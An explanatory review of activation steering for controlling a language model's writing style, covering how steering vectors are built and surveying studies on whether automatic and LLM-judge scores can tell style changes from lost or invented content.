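# Measuring whether activation steering changes style while preserving meaning and avoiding hallucination

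## What steering a model's style means and what has to be measured

Activation steering is a technique for controlling a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by changing the numbers it computes while it writes. To make the text more cheerful, for example, a developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state at each step, without changing the prompt. The method needs no retraining, and one number sets the strength of the effect. People who steer for style usually want the same answer in a different voice. Whether they get it is hard to test, because a model can make a summary of bad news sound cheerful either by choosing warmer words or by inventing some good news, and a measure of cheerfulness alone can't distinguish the two.

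### How a style vector is built and added

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers. In Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of that size. Each layer uses a token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens to compute an update, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

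Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute, and they change with every token. Steering changes only the activations, not the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

The bet behind the method is that a property such as cheerfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, find the direction by subtraction. They run many texts in the target style through the model, record the activations at a layer and average them, then do the same for texts in other styles. The difference between the two averages is the style vector v:

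v = (mean activation on target-style texts) − (mean activation on contrasting texts)

While the model writes, they add a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

h' = h + λv

The multiplier λ is the steering strength. An older method trained a separate vector for each target sentence. Konen and colleagues needed about 150 hours to do this for a set of restaurant reviews, but at most eight hours to record and average activations.

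Suppose a model's state had two numbers instead of 4,096. If the target-style texts average (2, 4) and the contrasting texts average (1, 1), then v = (1, 3). If the state partway through a sentence is h = (3, 1) and λ = 0.5, the steered state is (3 + 0.5 × 1, 1 + 0.5 × 3) = (3.5, 2.5). Setting λ to 0 leaves the state at (3, 1), and a negative λ pushes it away from the style. Setting λ to 2 gives (5, 7), which is higher on both numbers than either average. Pushing a real model's state too far degrades its output. Konen and colleagues got nonsense from some prompts when λ was too large, and Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, saw summaries collapse into repeated words, a failure known as degeneration. They attribute this to strong steering pushing the activations into states unlike those the model normally operates in.

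Research groups steer different layers and use different ranges of λ. Konen and colleagues steer three middle layers. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steer every layer and treat a λ of 0.15 as moderate. Braun and colleagues steer middle-to-late layers and see heavy damage only when λ exceeds 2. A value of λ therefore means little outside the set-up it came from.

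The subtraction has no way of knowing which differences are stylistic. Anything that differs on average between the two piles of text ends up in v. One of Konen and colleagues' datasets pairs lines of Shakespeare with modern translations, so most of the subject matter cancels out. Another consists of unpaired positive and negative restaurant reviews, and happy and angry diners had different evenings as well as different tones. The usual remedy is the contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in the wanted property. Such pairs are not always clean. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, had a model paraphrase an author's text so that one aspect of the style flipped and the meaning stayed put. This worked reliably for tone and vocabulary, but changes of structure or perspective tended to drag other aspects along. (Some later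 methods try to confine the edit to a subspace, a smaller set of directions, that holds style alone.)

### Where style ends and content begins

Content usually means what someone conveys, and style means how they convey it. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) starts from this distinction in its survey of style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style. It sets three conditions for success: the style has changed, the content has not, and the result reads as if a person wrote it. The second condition can be hard to judge, even in the survey's own example, which offers "What do you want?" as a casual counterpart to "Please, let us know of your needs". Both ask the same thing, but a customer might feel that the casual version changes more than the formality.

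Formality is easier than sentiment to change without changing meaning, since a formal notice and an informal one can give the same names and dates. A complaint that the soup was cold can't be made positive and remain a complaint, and "the soup was lovely" is a different claim. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of the rewriting field, concedes that sentiment is arguably not style. Researchers in the field still count it as style because they mostly define style by the labels on their data, and a method that learns from "formal" and "informal" labels can also learn from "positive" and "negative" ones.

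Work on steering has inherited this habit. Diallo and colleagues define style as "how something is said rather than what is said" and compare it to a filter that leaves the facts unchanged. But their list of typical styles includes emotion, sentiment and persona, which are hard to change without also changing what is said.

*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) makes a more useful distinction between two ways style and content are entangled. Rewriting an expert's text for lay readers can lose detail while keeping the meaning, whereas flipping a text's sentiment changes the meaning but keeps most of the detail. If that is right, the first kind of request should fail by leaving out information and the second by changing claims. There is still no agreed border between style and content. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 models that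 represent text as numerical vectors, using 96 datasets about style. No model was best on all of them, which fits their observation that researchers mean different things by "style". They also warn that style and content may not be fully separate.

Personas are the most awkward case because invented biographical details may be what a novelist wants but would mislead someone choosing an adviser. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name. Unsteered, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from its default assistant character, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. An economist persona claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

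A persona may also bring beliefs with it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and looked at claims that were respectable then but are false now, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries in an ether that transmits light. They trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Prompting a model to play the part changed its output but left the probe's readings largely unchanged. Training had more varied effects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on sample answers in character stood by the character's false claims in 14% of challenges, compared with 62% after a deeper form of character training. None of these methods was activation steering, so we can't tell from these results where a steered persona would fall. The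 results suggest that the depth of the change depends on the method as well as the character.

The workable definition of content preservation is therefore relative to the requested change. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, ask how well a rewrite keeps whatever that change does not cover. This still leaves room for judgement. One of their test items is a headline about the president of China having lunch with the president of Brazil, to be made more positive. The deliberately wrong rewrite has him eating with the Brazilian first lady instead. The rewrite meant to preserve the content adds that the two presidents are strengthening important ties, which the headline does not mention. A strict checker would call that an invention and a lenient one would call it part of the requested positive tone, so the two could report different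 error rates for the same text.

### Five rewrites of one sentence

The line between style and meaning is fairly clear when the target style is casual English. The table shows five possible outputs from a model steered towards casual writing, based on an invented notice: "The clinic will close at noon on Friday because two nurses are ill." Each output has two crude scores. The style score counts casual phrases ("heads up", "shutting", "off sick"), and the content score counts how many of the notice's 13 words remain.

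| Kind of output | Text | Casual phrases | Source words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful restyling | Heads up: the clinic is shutting at noon Friday, two nurses are off sick. | 3 | 8 |
| Near copy | The clinic will close at noon on Friday because two nurses are sick. | 0 | 12 |
| Substitution | Heads up: the clinic is shutting at noon Friday, two doctors are off sick. | 3 | 7 |
| Deletion | Heads up: the clinic is shutting Friday, two nurses are off sick. | 3 | 6 |
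| Insertion | Heads up: the clinic is shutting at noon Friday, two nurses are off sick with flu. | 3 | 8 |

The names of the three errors come from research on simplification, the rewriting of difficult text in plainer language. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) defines an insertion as information added to the original, a deletion as information dropped from it, and a substitution as information altered so that the meaning changes. One sentence can contain several errors, so the study's annotators grade each type separately, from 0 (none or trivial) through 1 (real, but the main idea survives) to 2 (the main idea is lost). The invented flu is probably a 1. The missing "at noon" is arguably worse, since a patient with a nine o'clock appointment would stay at home.

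The faithful version and all three faulty ones get the same style score. Only the near copy scores differently, because its style has hardly changed, though its content is fine. In practice, style scores come from trained classifiers, and *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that such classifiers can rely on subject matter that happens to go with a style.

Adding the content score helps less than one might hope. It puts the near copy first, which rewards a model for doing nothing. It docks a point for the doctors and two for the missing hour, and it rates the invented flu exactly as high as the faithful restyling. Counting in the other direction, as the share of the output's words that come from the notice, does separate those two, at 8 of 14 for the faithful version and 8 of 16 for the flu. But a harmless "sorry, folks" would cost just as much as "with flu" does. Pauli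 and colleagues argue that a content score has to take account of the change somebody asked for, and this is the reason. (How well the scores in actual use agree with human readers is a separate matter.)

Deletions need particular care because good writers also delete material. Devaraj and colleagues had annotators check 400 sentence pairs from the test portion of Newsela, a collection of news stories that professional editors rewrote for easier reading. At the simplest reading level, 84% of the pairs had a deletion of grade 1 or 2, and 43% of the pairs at that level had lost the main idea. Software matched the sentences, so some of the missing material may be in a neighbouring sentence. Even so, a raw count of deletions would treat many competent edits as errors. Devaraj and colleagues use "error" to include changes that some users would accept.

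### Faithful to the source, or true

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, factuality is agreement with the world, and a sentence can have either one without the other. If the two nurses really do have flu, the insertion is true even though nothing in the notice supports it. If the notice has the time wrong and the clinic closes at one, the faithful restyling repeats a false claim. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, distinguishes faithfulness from factuality by what the output is checked against. Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, but *HalluLens* reserves it for conflict with the user's input or the training data. "Fabrication" is a narrower term for a claim that neither the source nor the facts support, as the flu claim would be if the nurses had food poisoning.

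The distinction affects the error counts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines it for question answering, where a checker compares a model's answer with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if it makes at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual rule, it counts only if some claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false. The two rules agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference does not support, which only the faithfulness rule counts as a hallucination.

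Steering for style may produce many cases of this last kind. If a chatty or enthusiastic voice makes answers longer with added detail, a checker that follows the faithfulness rule will report more hallucinations even if every addition is true. Faithfulness is usually the right standard for a summary or a rewrite, where the reader expects only what is in the source, as Valjakka and colleagues accept. It is usually too strict for an open question with a five-word reference answer.

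### What the unsteered model gets wrong

Models make factual errors even without steering. Valjakka and colleagues had people check 900 answers from three small open models, and the share with a factual error ranged from 38% for Gemma-2-9B to 51% for Mistral-7B. A third of the questions came from a hard set that requires several steps of reasoning, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Still, if someone had steered one of these models and then counted its errors, the count would have included many that the steering didn't cause.

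The effect of steering should be measured against an unsteered control, which is the same model on the same task with λ = 0. Braun and colleagues included this control when they checked news summaries by hand for contradictions of the source article. They counted 10 contradictions in 25 summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered towards negative sentiment at λ = −1.5, and 4 at λ = 0. Steering therefore explains at most the six additional contradictions, and with only 25 summaries per setting, some of that difference could be chance. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so even two unsteered runs on the same article can differ, and a careful comparison needs several outputs for each setting. The style score needs the same control, because a model that already writes casually will score well for casual style even if the steering vector does nothing.

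A control cannot make up for badly chosen prompts. Konen and colleagues tested their steering vectors on 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 subjective ones, such as what German bread rolls taste like. Steering for sentiment shifted the tone of the subjective answers but made no notable difference to the factual ones, which mostly stayed neutral. Such prompts make it hard to measure style and truth together, because the factual answers are easy to check but leave little room for style, and the subjective questions have no correct answer to check against.

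## Studies that check the automatic scores against human judgement

Reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers who test style control usually score them with software. Many of the scores come from older fields such as machine translation and may not work for restyled text. To check a score, researchers ask people to rate a set of rewrites, run the software on the same rewrites and compute the correlation between the two sets of numbers. A correlation of 1 means that the score rises exactly in step with the human ratings, 0 means that there is no such relationship, and a negative value means that the score tends to be higher for rewrites that people rate lower. Some papers report Pearson's coefficient, which uses the ratings themselves, and others report Spearman's, which uses only their rank order, so small differences between papers' correlations mean little.

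### How the style scores work

The usual measure of style strength is a classifier, a model trained on texts with labels such as "formal" and "informal". It labels each output, and the share of outputs with the target label is the system's style accuracy. Pauli and colleagues point out that this method needs labelled texts for every style, and that a yes-or-no label can't show how far the style has moved. The classifier's confidence only partly shows this, since a classifier can be 99% confident that a mildly cheerful text is cheerful. Liu and colleagues also found that a classifier may be responding to the topic rather than the style.

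Authorship embeddings suit requests of the form "write like this person", where no label exists. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. In this case its training pulls texts in the same style together and pushes texts in different styles apart, ideally whatever their subject. To compare texts with vectors a and b, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

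The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wegmann and StyleDistance are two widely used English style-embedding models.

An LLM judge needs no training for the particular style. Someone describes the style in a prompt, adds the text and asks for a mark, often from 1 to 5. *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this method, used 732 restaurant reviews that three older systems had rewritten to flip the sentiment and that people had already rated. It averaged each judge's marks over 11 differently worded prompts. The correlation with human ratings of style varied widely between LLMs. It was 0.57 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 0.18 for Llama 2 70B and −0.13 for a small Falcon model. The best classifier reached 0.50.

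### How the content scores work

BLEU, from machine translation, calculates the proportions of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a comparison text. It combines the four proportions into one score and lowers it if the output is too short. METEOR is similar but also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. The comparison text was originally a human translation, but few style datasets include reference answers, so researchers often compare the output with the source text instead.

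Other scores compare meanings through vectors. BERTScore gives each token a vector that depends on its context, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. It can therefore score "shutting" as quite similar to "close". It will probably also score "doctors" as quite similar to "nurses", because the two words appear in similar contexts. Embedding cosine is cruder because it compares one vector for the whole source with one for the whole output. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings.

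QuestEval works by question and answer. It generates questions from one text, answers them from the other and checks whether the answers match. For the notice about the clinic, it might ask when the clinic closes. An output without "at noon" has no answer to give. Questions can also run the other way, from output to source, and a question about what illness the nurses have would then expose the invented flu. (Claim-by-claim checks of summaries develop this idea further.)

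None of these scores accounts for the requested change, but an LLM judge can. Pauli and colleagues told their judge which style the rewrite was meant to have and asked how well the rest of the meaning was preserved.

The wording of a prompt that asks for a content score can determine the result. In the study by Ostheimer and colleagues, the content prompt whose scores agreed best with human ratings used a scale from 0 (completely different topic) to 1 (identical topic). Their worked example changes "Overall, it was horrible" to "Overall, it was great" and receives a 1. That score is arguably correct for sentiment transfer, where the task is to reverse the sentiment. The same prompt would be a poor check on a model steered to sound cheerful about a news story, because a summary can stay on topic while reversing what happened.

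### Why similarity scores penalise restyling and reward copying

A similarity score falls for both wanted changes of style and unwanted changes of content, so a system that restyles a text more thoroughly appears to lose more content. Pauli and colleagues list several earlier papers that describe this long-known problem, and many newer papers that still use the scores.

Their headline about the two presidents shows the fault clearly. The table gives each version's overlap with the source, "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words, the two simplest components of BLEU.

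| Output | Words found in the source | Word pairs found in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to keep the content: "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch" | 3 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| Wrong lunch guest: "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady" | 6 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Exact copy of the source | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |

The rewrite that names the wrong guest scores high on word overlap, and an unchanged copy of the source gets full marks. A copy should fail on style, but one of the earlier papers that Pauli and colleagues discuss notes that a system can get around this by attaching a few style words to the source sentence. "Wonderful! President of China lunches with Brazilian President" would keep nearly all of its overlap and might well satisfy a sentiment classifier, but readers would not consider it a good positive headline.

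As the steering strength λ rises, the output moves further from the source, so a similarity score will fall even if every fact survives. A graph of style against "content" will then show a trade-off. At low λ, the same score will be high because the model hardly changes the text. This graph can't by itself establish that steering damages content, or that weaker steering preserves it while substantially changing the text.

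### A test set that reversed the ranking

For a long time, similarity scores agreed with human judgement better than expected for measures so badly suited to the job. Ostheimer and colleagues found correlations with human ratings of content of 0.42 for METEOR, 0.34 for BLEU and 0.40 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT, a language model that could read both sentences, therefore did no better than METEOR, which counts matching words.

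Pauli and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring content on five existing collections of system outputs, covering sentiment, formality, simplification, medical language for lay readers and the rewriting of inappropriate arguments. BERTScore had the highest average correlation with human judgement, at 0.69, and the Llama 3 judge reached 0.64. On rewrites by people, the judge did better, with 0.59 against 0.45 for BERTScore, so the ranking evidently depended on which texts were scored.

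The researchers built a set of 500 rewrites, two for each source sentence. One changes the style a great deal but keeps the content, while the other changes the style only a little, stays close to the original wording and contains a planted error (a swapped, missing or invented fact). The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites themselves, half on sentiment and half on removing abuse. GPT-4o-mini produced the other 400, which make headlines catchier, emails politer, requests more persuasive and slangy sentences more formal. For politeness, for example, it first rewrote the sources to be "a lot more" polite, then separately rewrote them to be "a bit more" polite with an error added.

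Three crowdworkers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for style and for content. Under their instructions, a rewrite could not drop, invent or confuse facts unless the requested change required it. The raters agreed well on content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The average style rating was 4.27, so most of the rewrites changed style as intended.

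| Content score | Five sets of system outputs (average) | New set, all 500 | New set, 50 sentiment items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | −0.07 | −0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Token likelihood, 8B model | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

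BERTScore and cosine lose almost all their agreement with people, and BLEU on the sentiment items is close to a reliable guide to which rewrite is wrong. The judge improves. Changing the wording of its prompt made little difference here, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.83, whereas on the older restaurant reviews four wordings gave anything from 0.17 to 0.36. (The paper describes the judge as Llama 3 70B, but its appendix names an 8-billion-parameter model under that heading, so the size is uncertain.)

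### Scoring by token likelihood

Pauli and colleagues also propose a cheaper score that takes the requested style into account. It uses a small language model but never asks for a mark. Instead, it measures how predictable each token of the rewrite is, given the source and one of three instructions: rewrite this in the requested style, paraphrase this, or repeat this. Call the three probabilities of the i-th token p_style, p_para and p_repeat. For a rewrite of n tokens, the content score is

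C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_para, p_repeat)

and the style score is

S = (1/n) Σ [p_style − max(p_para, p_repeat)]

A token lowers the content score only slightly if at least one instruction explains it. It counts towards the style score if the style instruction explains it better than the other two instructions do.

In the casual version of the clinic notice with the invented flu, suppose the model gives "off" (in "off sick") a probability of 0.5 for a casual rewrite, 0.2 for a paraphrase and 0.01 for a repetition. The token then adds log 0.5, or about −0.7, to the content sum and 0.3 to the style sum. If the probabilities for "flu" are 0.01, 0.008 and 0.001, it adds about −4.6 to the content sum and almost nothing to the style sum, so the invention stands out. A straight copy rightly scores well on C, but its S is low or negative because every token is most probable under the repeat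 instruction. Together, the two scores therefore penalise copying, which BLEU does not.

The formula penalises wording that the model rates as unlikely, so a fresh but harmless phrase can be penalised as much as a false detail. A fabrication that the model rates as likely in the requested style receives only a small penalty. "Strengthen important ties", for example, is a likely phrase in a positive headline about two presidents, and such cases may help to explain why the correlation on sentiment was only 0.09. The method can also miss omitted facts, because the sum covers only tokens in the output. Deleting "at noon" affects the score only if it makes the next word less likely.

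Still, the small model's 0.57 is far better than the result of any similarity score on the new set. The method measured style strength less consistently. It beat the Llama judge on two of the six datasets, the reviews and the inappropriate arguments, but its scores showed no correlation with human judgements on one collection of simplified sentences.

### How far the reversal carries

The new set is a stress test that pairs big style changes with intact content and small style changes with errors, so any score that measures closeness to the source was bound to do badly. If it had paired big style changes with errors instead, BLEU would have done well. The experiment shows that similarity scores cannot tell style changes from errors, but it does not measure how often this misleads people on ordinary outputs.

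A high correlation with human ratings on ordinary outputs does not prove that a score is valid either. In one of the simplification datasets, the human ratings for style and content correlate at 0.71, so outputs rated highly for one tend to be rated highly for the other. A score can therefore correlate with the content ratings while measuring something else. Pauli and colleagues suspect that successful system outputs in these datasets happen to resemble their sources. In the restaurant reviews, style and content ratings correlate negatively (−0.34), so outputs with stronger changes of sentiment tend to get lower content ratings.

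The judge's 0.82 also warrants some caution, because none of the 500 rewrites came from a steered model. GPT-4o-mini wrote four-fifths of the items and inserted their errors as instructed, one per sentence. A steered model's errors may be vaguer and spread over several paragraphs.

Steering probably resembles a mixture of these situations. Very strong steering damages style, content and grammar together, and almost any score will reflect that. Moderate steering is more interesting because it clearly changes the voice but may or may not change the facts. This is close to the conflict that Pauli and colleagues constructed, so a plain similarity score is least trustworthy in this range.

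### Ordinary outputs in other tasks and languages

Similarity scores did better in later work on real system outputs. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) studied detoxification, which means removing abuse from a text while keeping its meaning. Its main dataset has human ratings of outputs from 20 systems in nine languages. On content, a score based on embedding cosine agreed with the human ratings better than six LLM judges did in six of the nine languages. On toxicity, the style dimension here, the judges agreed better in every language except Chinese.

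The simplest score, cosine similarity between the embeddings of the toxic source and the output, correlated better with human ratings than the other embedding scores and several supposedly stronger alternatives in five languages. Protasov and colleagues expected it to do badly because it ignores the human-written model answers. They suggest that the raters may have favoured outputs close to the source and marked down legitimate paraphrases. If so, the human ratings share the score's bias, and a high correlation between them is weaker evidence that the score is accurate.

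*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) covers sentiment and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali. GPT-4 judged style well, with correlations with human ratings of 0.74 to 0.92, compared with 0.36 to 0.61 for classifier accuracy. On content, GPT-4's correlations were only 0.39 to 0.51. Embedding cosine similarity ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 on content and did better than GPT-4 on English sentiment (0.54 against 0.42). Llama 3.1 8B judged style very poorly when asked for a graded score (−0.17 to 0.20) and somewhat better when asked for a yes or no.

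They also tried blanking out the style words before comparing the texts, as a fix. The resulting masked cosine had a lower correlation with human judgement than ordinary cosine in all five combinations of task and language. A list of style words probably misses much of what changes in a rewrite, and blanking out a word like "horrible" also removes part of the review's content.

Many papers combine style, content and fluency into a single score, often by multiplying them. An output with 0.9 for style and 0.5 for content then gets the same 0.45 as one with those scores reversed, although the first may contain false claims and the second may only be dull. When Mukherjee and colleagues combined the best of the established scores, the result's correlation with overall human ratings ranged from −0.04 to 0.32. When they asked GPT-4 directly for an overall score, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.78.

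The choice of score can also change how systems rank. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a detoxification system that ranked first in several languages under a competition's original automatic scores. It fell to third when the scores came from an LLM judge trained on human preferences.

### Recognising style when the subject stays the same

Style scores other than classifiers can also mistake subject matter for style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested scores for this by using them to choose which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a sample of an author's writing. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

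The 636 items come in three versions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the wrong candidate is by another author and in another genre, such as a news report paired with song lyrics. In the middle version, both candidates belong to the same genre. In the hardest, one model wrote both candidates in response to the same request, once with a sample of the author's writing and once without.

| Score | Different genre | Same genre, different author | Same model and request |
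|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |
| BLEU | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| StyleDistance | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| Wegmann | 91% | 67% | 56% |

The last column is closest to a steering experiment, which compares one model's answers to the same prompt with and without the style. In that column, the two style embeddings do only slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU is within the margin of error. Some of the drop may come from the model that wrote the imitations rather than from the scores. If it failed to pick up the author's style from the sample, there was little to detect. Jangra and colleagues note that the imitations often missed habits such as odd capitalisation and niche slang.

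Small judge models scored below chance, partly because the prompt let them answer "both" or "none". When the researchers forced Llama 3.1 8B to choose one option, its average accuracy rose from 38% to 51%, which is about chance. In a small side study, people also found style harder to judge than content, agreeing on 78% of content comparisons and 64% of style comparisons.

### Newer judges

One might expect stronger models to have solved this by now. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, tested 32 scores in ten languages, including judges as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The task was again to rewrite a text in the style of a sample. Three native speakers rated each rewrite for style, for factual agreement with the source, for usability and for leakage, meaning content that slips in from the style sample. (A steering vector built from restaurant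 reviews could cause something similar if it put waiters into a story about a court case.)

For leakage, the best judges' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human judgements. For factual agreement, the best judges reached about 0.5, not far above the 0.41 obtained by counting edited characters. Correlations were lowest for style, where the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest at 0.40, compared with 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.07 for GPT-5.5.

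Comparing two rewrites of the same text was easier than scoring one on its own. The researchers kept the pairs on which people saw a clear difference and measured the judges' agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strong judges reached about 0.9 on facts, but agreement on style never exceeded 0.52. Showing the judge the steered and unsteered outputs side by side may therefore be a better way to check whether steering added errors, at least when the errors are obvious.

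The very low style correlations are partly an effect of averaging over languages. Embedding cosine, for example, agrees with people in most languages but runs strongly against them in Frisian and Japanese, so the average comes out near zero. Jangra and de Wynter therefore prefer to calibrate each score, which means learning from some human-rated texts how its values map onto human marks in a given language. They then test the calibrated score on other texts and compute

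quality = (E_mean − E_score) / (E_mean − E_human)

where E_mean is the error from always predicting the average mark, E_score is the error of the calibrated score, and E_human is the error of one rater's marks as a guide to the other raters. A quality of 0 means that the score adds nothing, and 1 means that it does as well as a typical rater.

After calibration, GPT-5.5 rises to 0.37 on style, slightly below embedding cosine at 0.43. Combining all 32 scores reaches 0.78, apparently because each captures a different part of what people mean by style. The gain is smaller for factual agreement, from 0.50 for GPT-5.5 alone to 0.61 for the combination. This approach requires new human ratings, which covered about 200 rewrites per language in this study.

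The LLM judges did worst on English, where even a combination of all of them had a quality of 0 on style. Jangra and de Wynter attribute this to raters who agreed closely and gave most texts similar marks, which makes the average mark hard to beat. The result reflects this dataset as much as the judges, but it is still a reason to doubt English style scores that haven't been checked against human ratings.

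Small local judges also agree only weakly with human scores outside style transfer. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports correlations of 0.28 for Llama 3 8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B on general answer quality. A judge can give consistent scores across repeated runs and still disagree with human raters.

### Judges that respond to presentation

A judge that scores the content of steered text has to ignore style, and there is some evidence that LLM judges do this poorly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. In a check on 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

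*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) applies the same approach to scientific ideas. It rewrites each idea in several styles while keeping the substance fixed, to measure how much presentation affects a judge's verdict. Both papers study judgements of quality rather than of content preservation, and a judge asked a precise question about facts may be less easily swayed. But a steered model that starts writing in confident bullet points could still score higher for accuracy without being more accurate.

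Random errors in the scores for individual texts largely cancel out when the scores are averaged over many outputs. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) compared human and LLM style scores averaged for five models and four target styles. The averages correlated at 0.86, far above the figures for single texts in most of the studies above. Steering experiments usually compare averages at different values of λ, so a judge that is unreliable on any one output can still be used to detect a rise in style strength.

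Averaging over more outputs does not remove systematic errors. A similarity score that deducts points for every restyled word will show the same false loss of content with 10,000 outputs as with 100. Averages can also hide rare fabrications. If one summary in 50 contains an invented fact and a perfect judge lowers its mark from 5 to 2, the average falls by only 0.06, which is easy to mistake for noise.

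## Rewriting experiments that compare a source text with its steered version

In a rewriting experiment, the model receives a text and has to rewrite it in another style. This is the most direct test of whether steering preserves content, because the source determines what the output should say. Anything missing, added or altered is an error unless the requested style calls for it. If a notice says that a clinic closes at noon, for example, the casual version should say so too, and a checker needs only the two texts to verify this. Errors are harder to identify in other tasks, because an open question has many good answers and a summary has to leave out most of its source.

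A researcher could produce a few hundred rewrites with and without steering and count the errors in each set. Studies of steered rewriting have so far relied mostly on automatic scores for content, such as similarity, entailment, translation quality or topic. Tran and colleagues also asked people which of two rewrites better preserved the meaning, but those preferences don't show how many errors each rewrite contained. The evidence about fabrication is therefore indirect.

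### Switching off style neurons

*Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) describes an early method that edits individual neurons, which are single entries in a layer's activations, instead of adding a vector. The researchers ran texts in two styles, such as informal and formal, through Llama 3 8B and recorded which neurons responded most strongly to each. Many neurons responded to both styles. The neurons that an older method selected for Democratic and Republican texts overlapped by nearly 95%. The researchers discarded the shared neurons and set those specific to the source style to zero while the model rewrote the text. Setting neurons to zero made the output less fluent, so they also adjusted the word probabilities by comparing the model's last few layers.

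The experiments covered six pairs of styles in both directions. Style accuracy was higher than the unedited model's in all 12 cases, rising from 80.0% to 80.8% for rewriting informal text as formal and from 63.8% to 73.4% for rewriting Shakespeare in modern English. The embedding similarity between source and output fell in nine of the 12. Some of that drop probably doesn't reflect lost meaning, because the unedited model sometimes copied the source, which raises similarity. It returned 34% of polite texts unchanged when asked to make them impolite.

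The printed examples suggest that some of the loss of meaning was real. The edited model turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but changes who opens it. When it made a student's message formal, it dropped the opening "i don't know". Lai and colleagues did not count fabrications, so we cannot tell how common such changes were.

Later work also cast doubt on choosing neurons by how strongly they respond to a style. In *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), removing neurons that responded strongly to literary prose improved the model's style, so a neuron that responds to a style does not necessarily help produce it.

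### One steering direction for each aspect of style

Tran and colleagues ran a much larger test with steering vectors, using Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The model rewrites one person's text in the style of another, based only on a sample of the other person's writing, called an exemplar. The Reddit task pairs 16 posts from each of 15 authors with 15 target authors, which gives 3,600 rewrites. The Twitter task has 1,496 pairs, each with an exemplar of nine posts, and the long-form task has 100 pairs.

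The method builds a separate direction for each of four aspects of style: tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. Each direction contrasts the exemplar with four paraphrases that flip the aspect in question. If h(t) is the mean activation on the exemplar t, and t₁ to t₄ are the paraphrases, the direction for that aspect is

s = h(t) − ¼ [h(t₁) + h(t₂) + h(t₃) + h(t₄)]

The four directions are then merged into one vector, with more weight on entries that are large and point the same way across aspects. (How these directions relate to one another is a question about the model's internals.)

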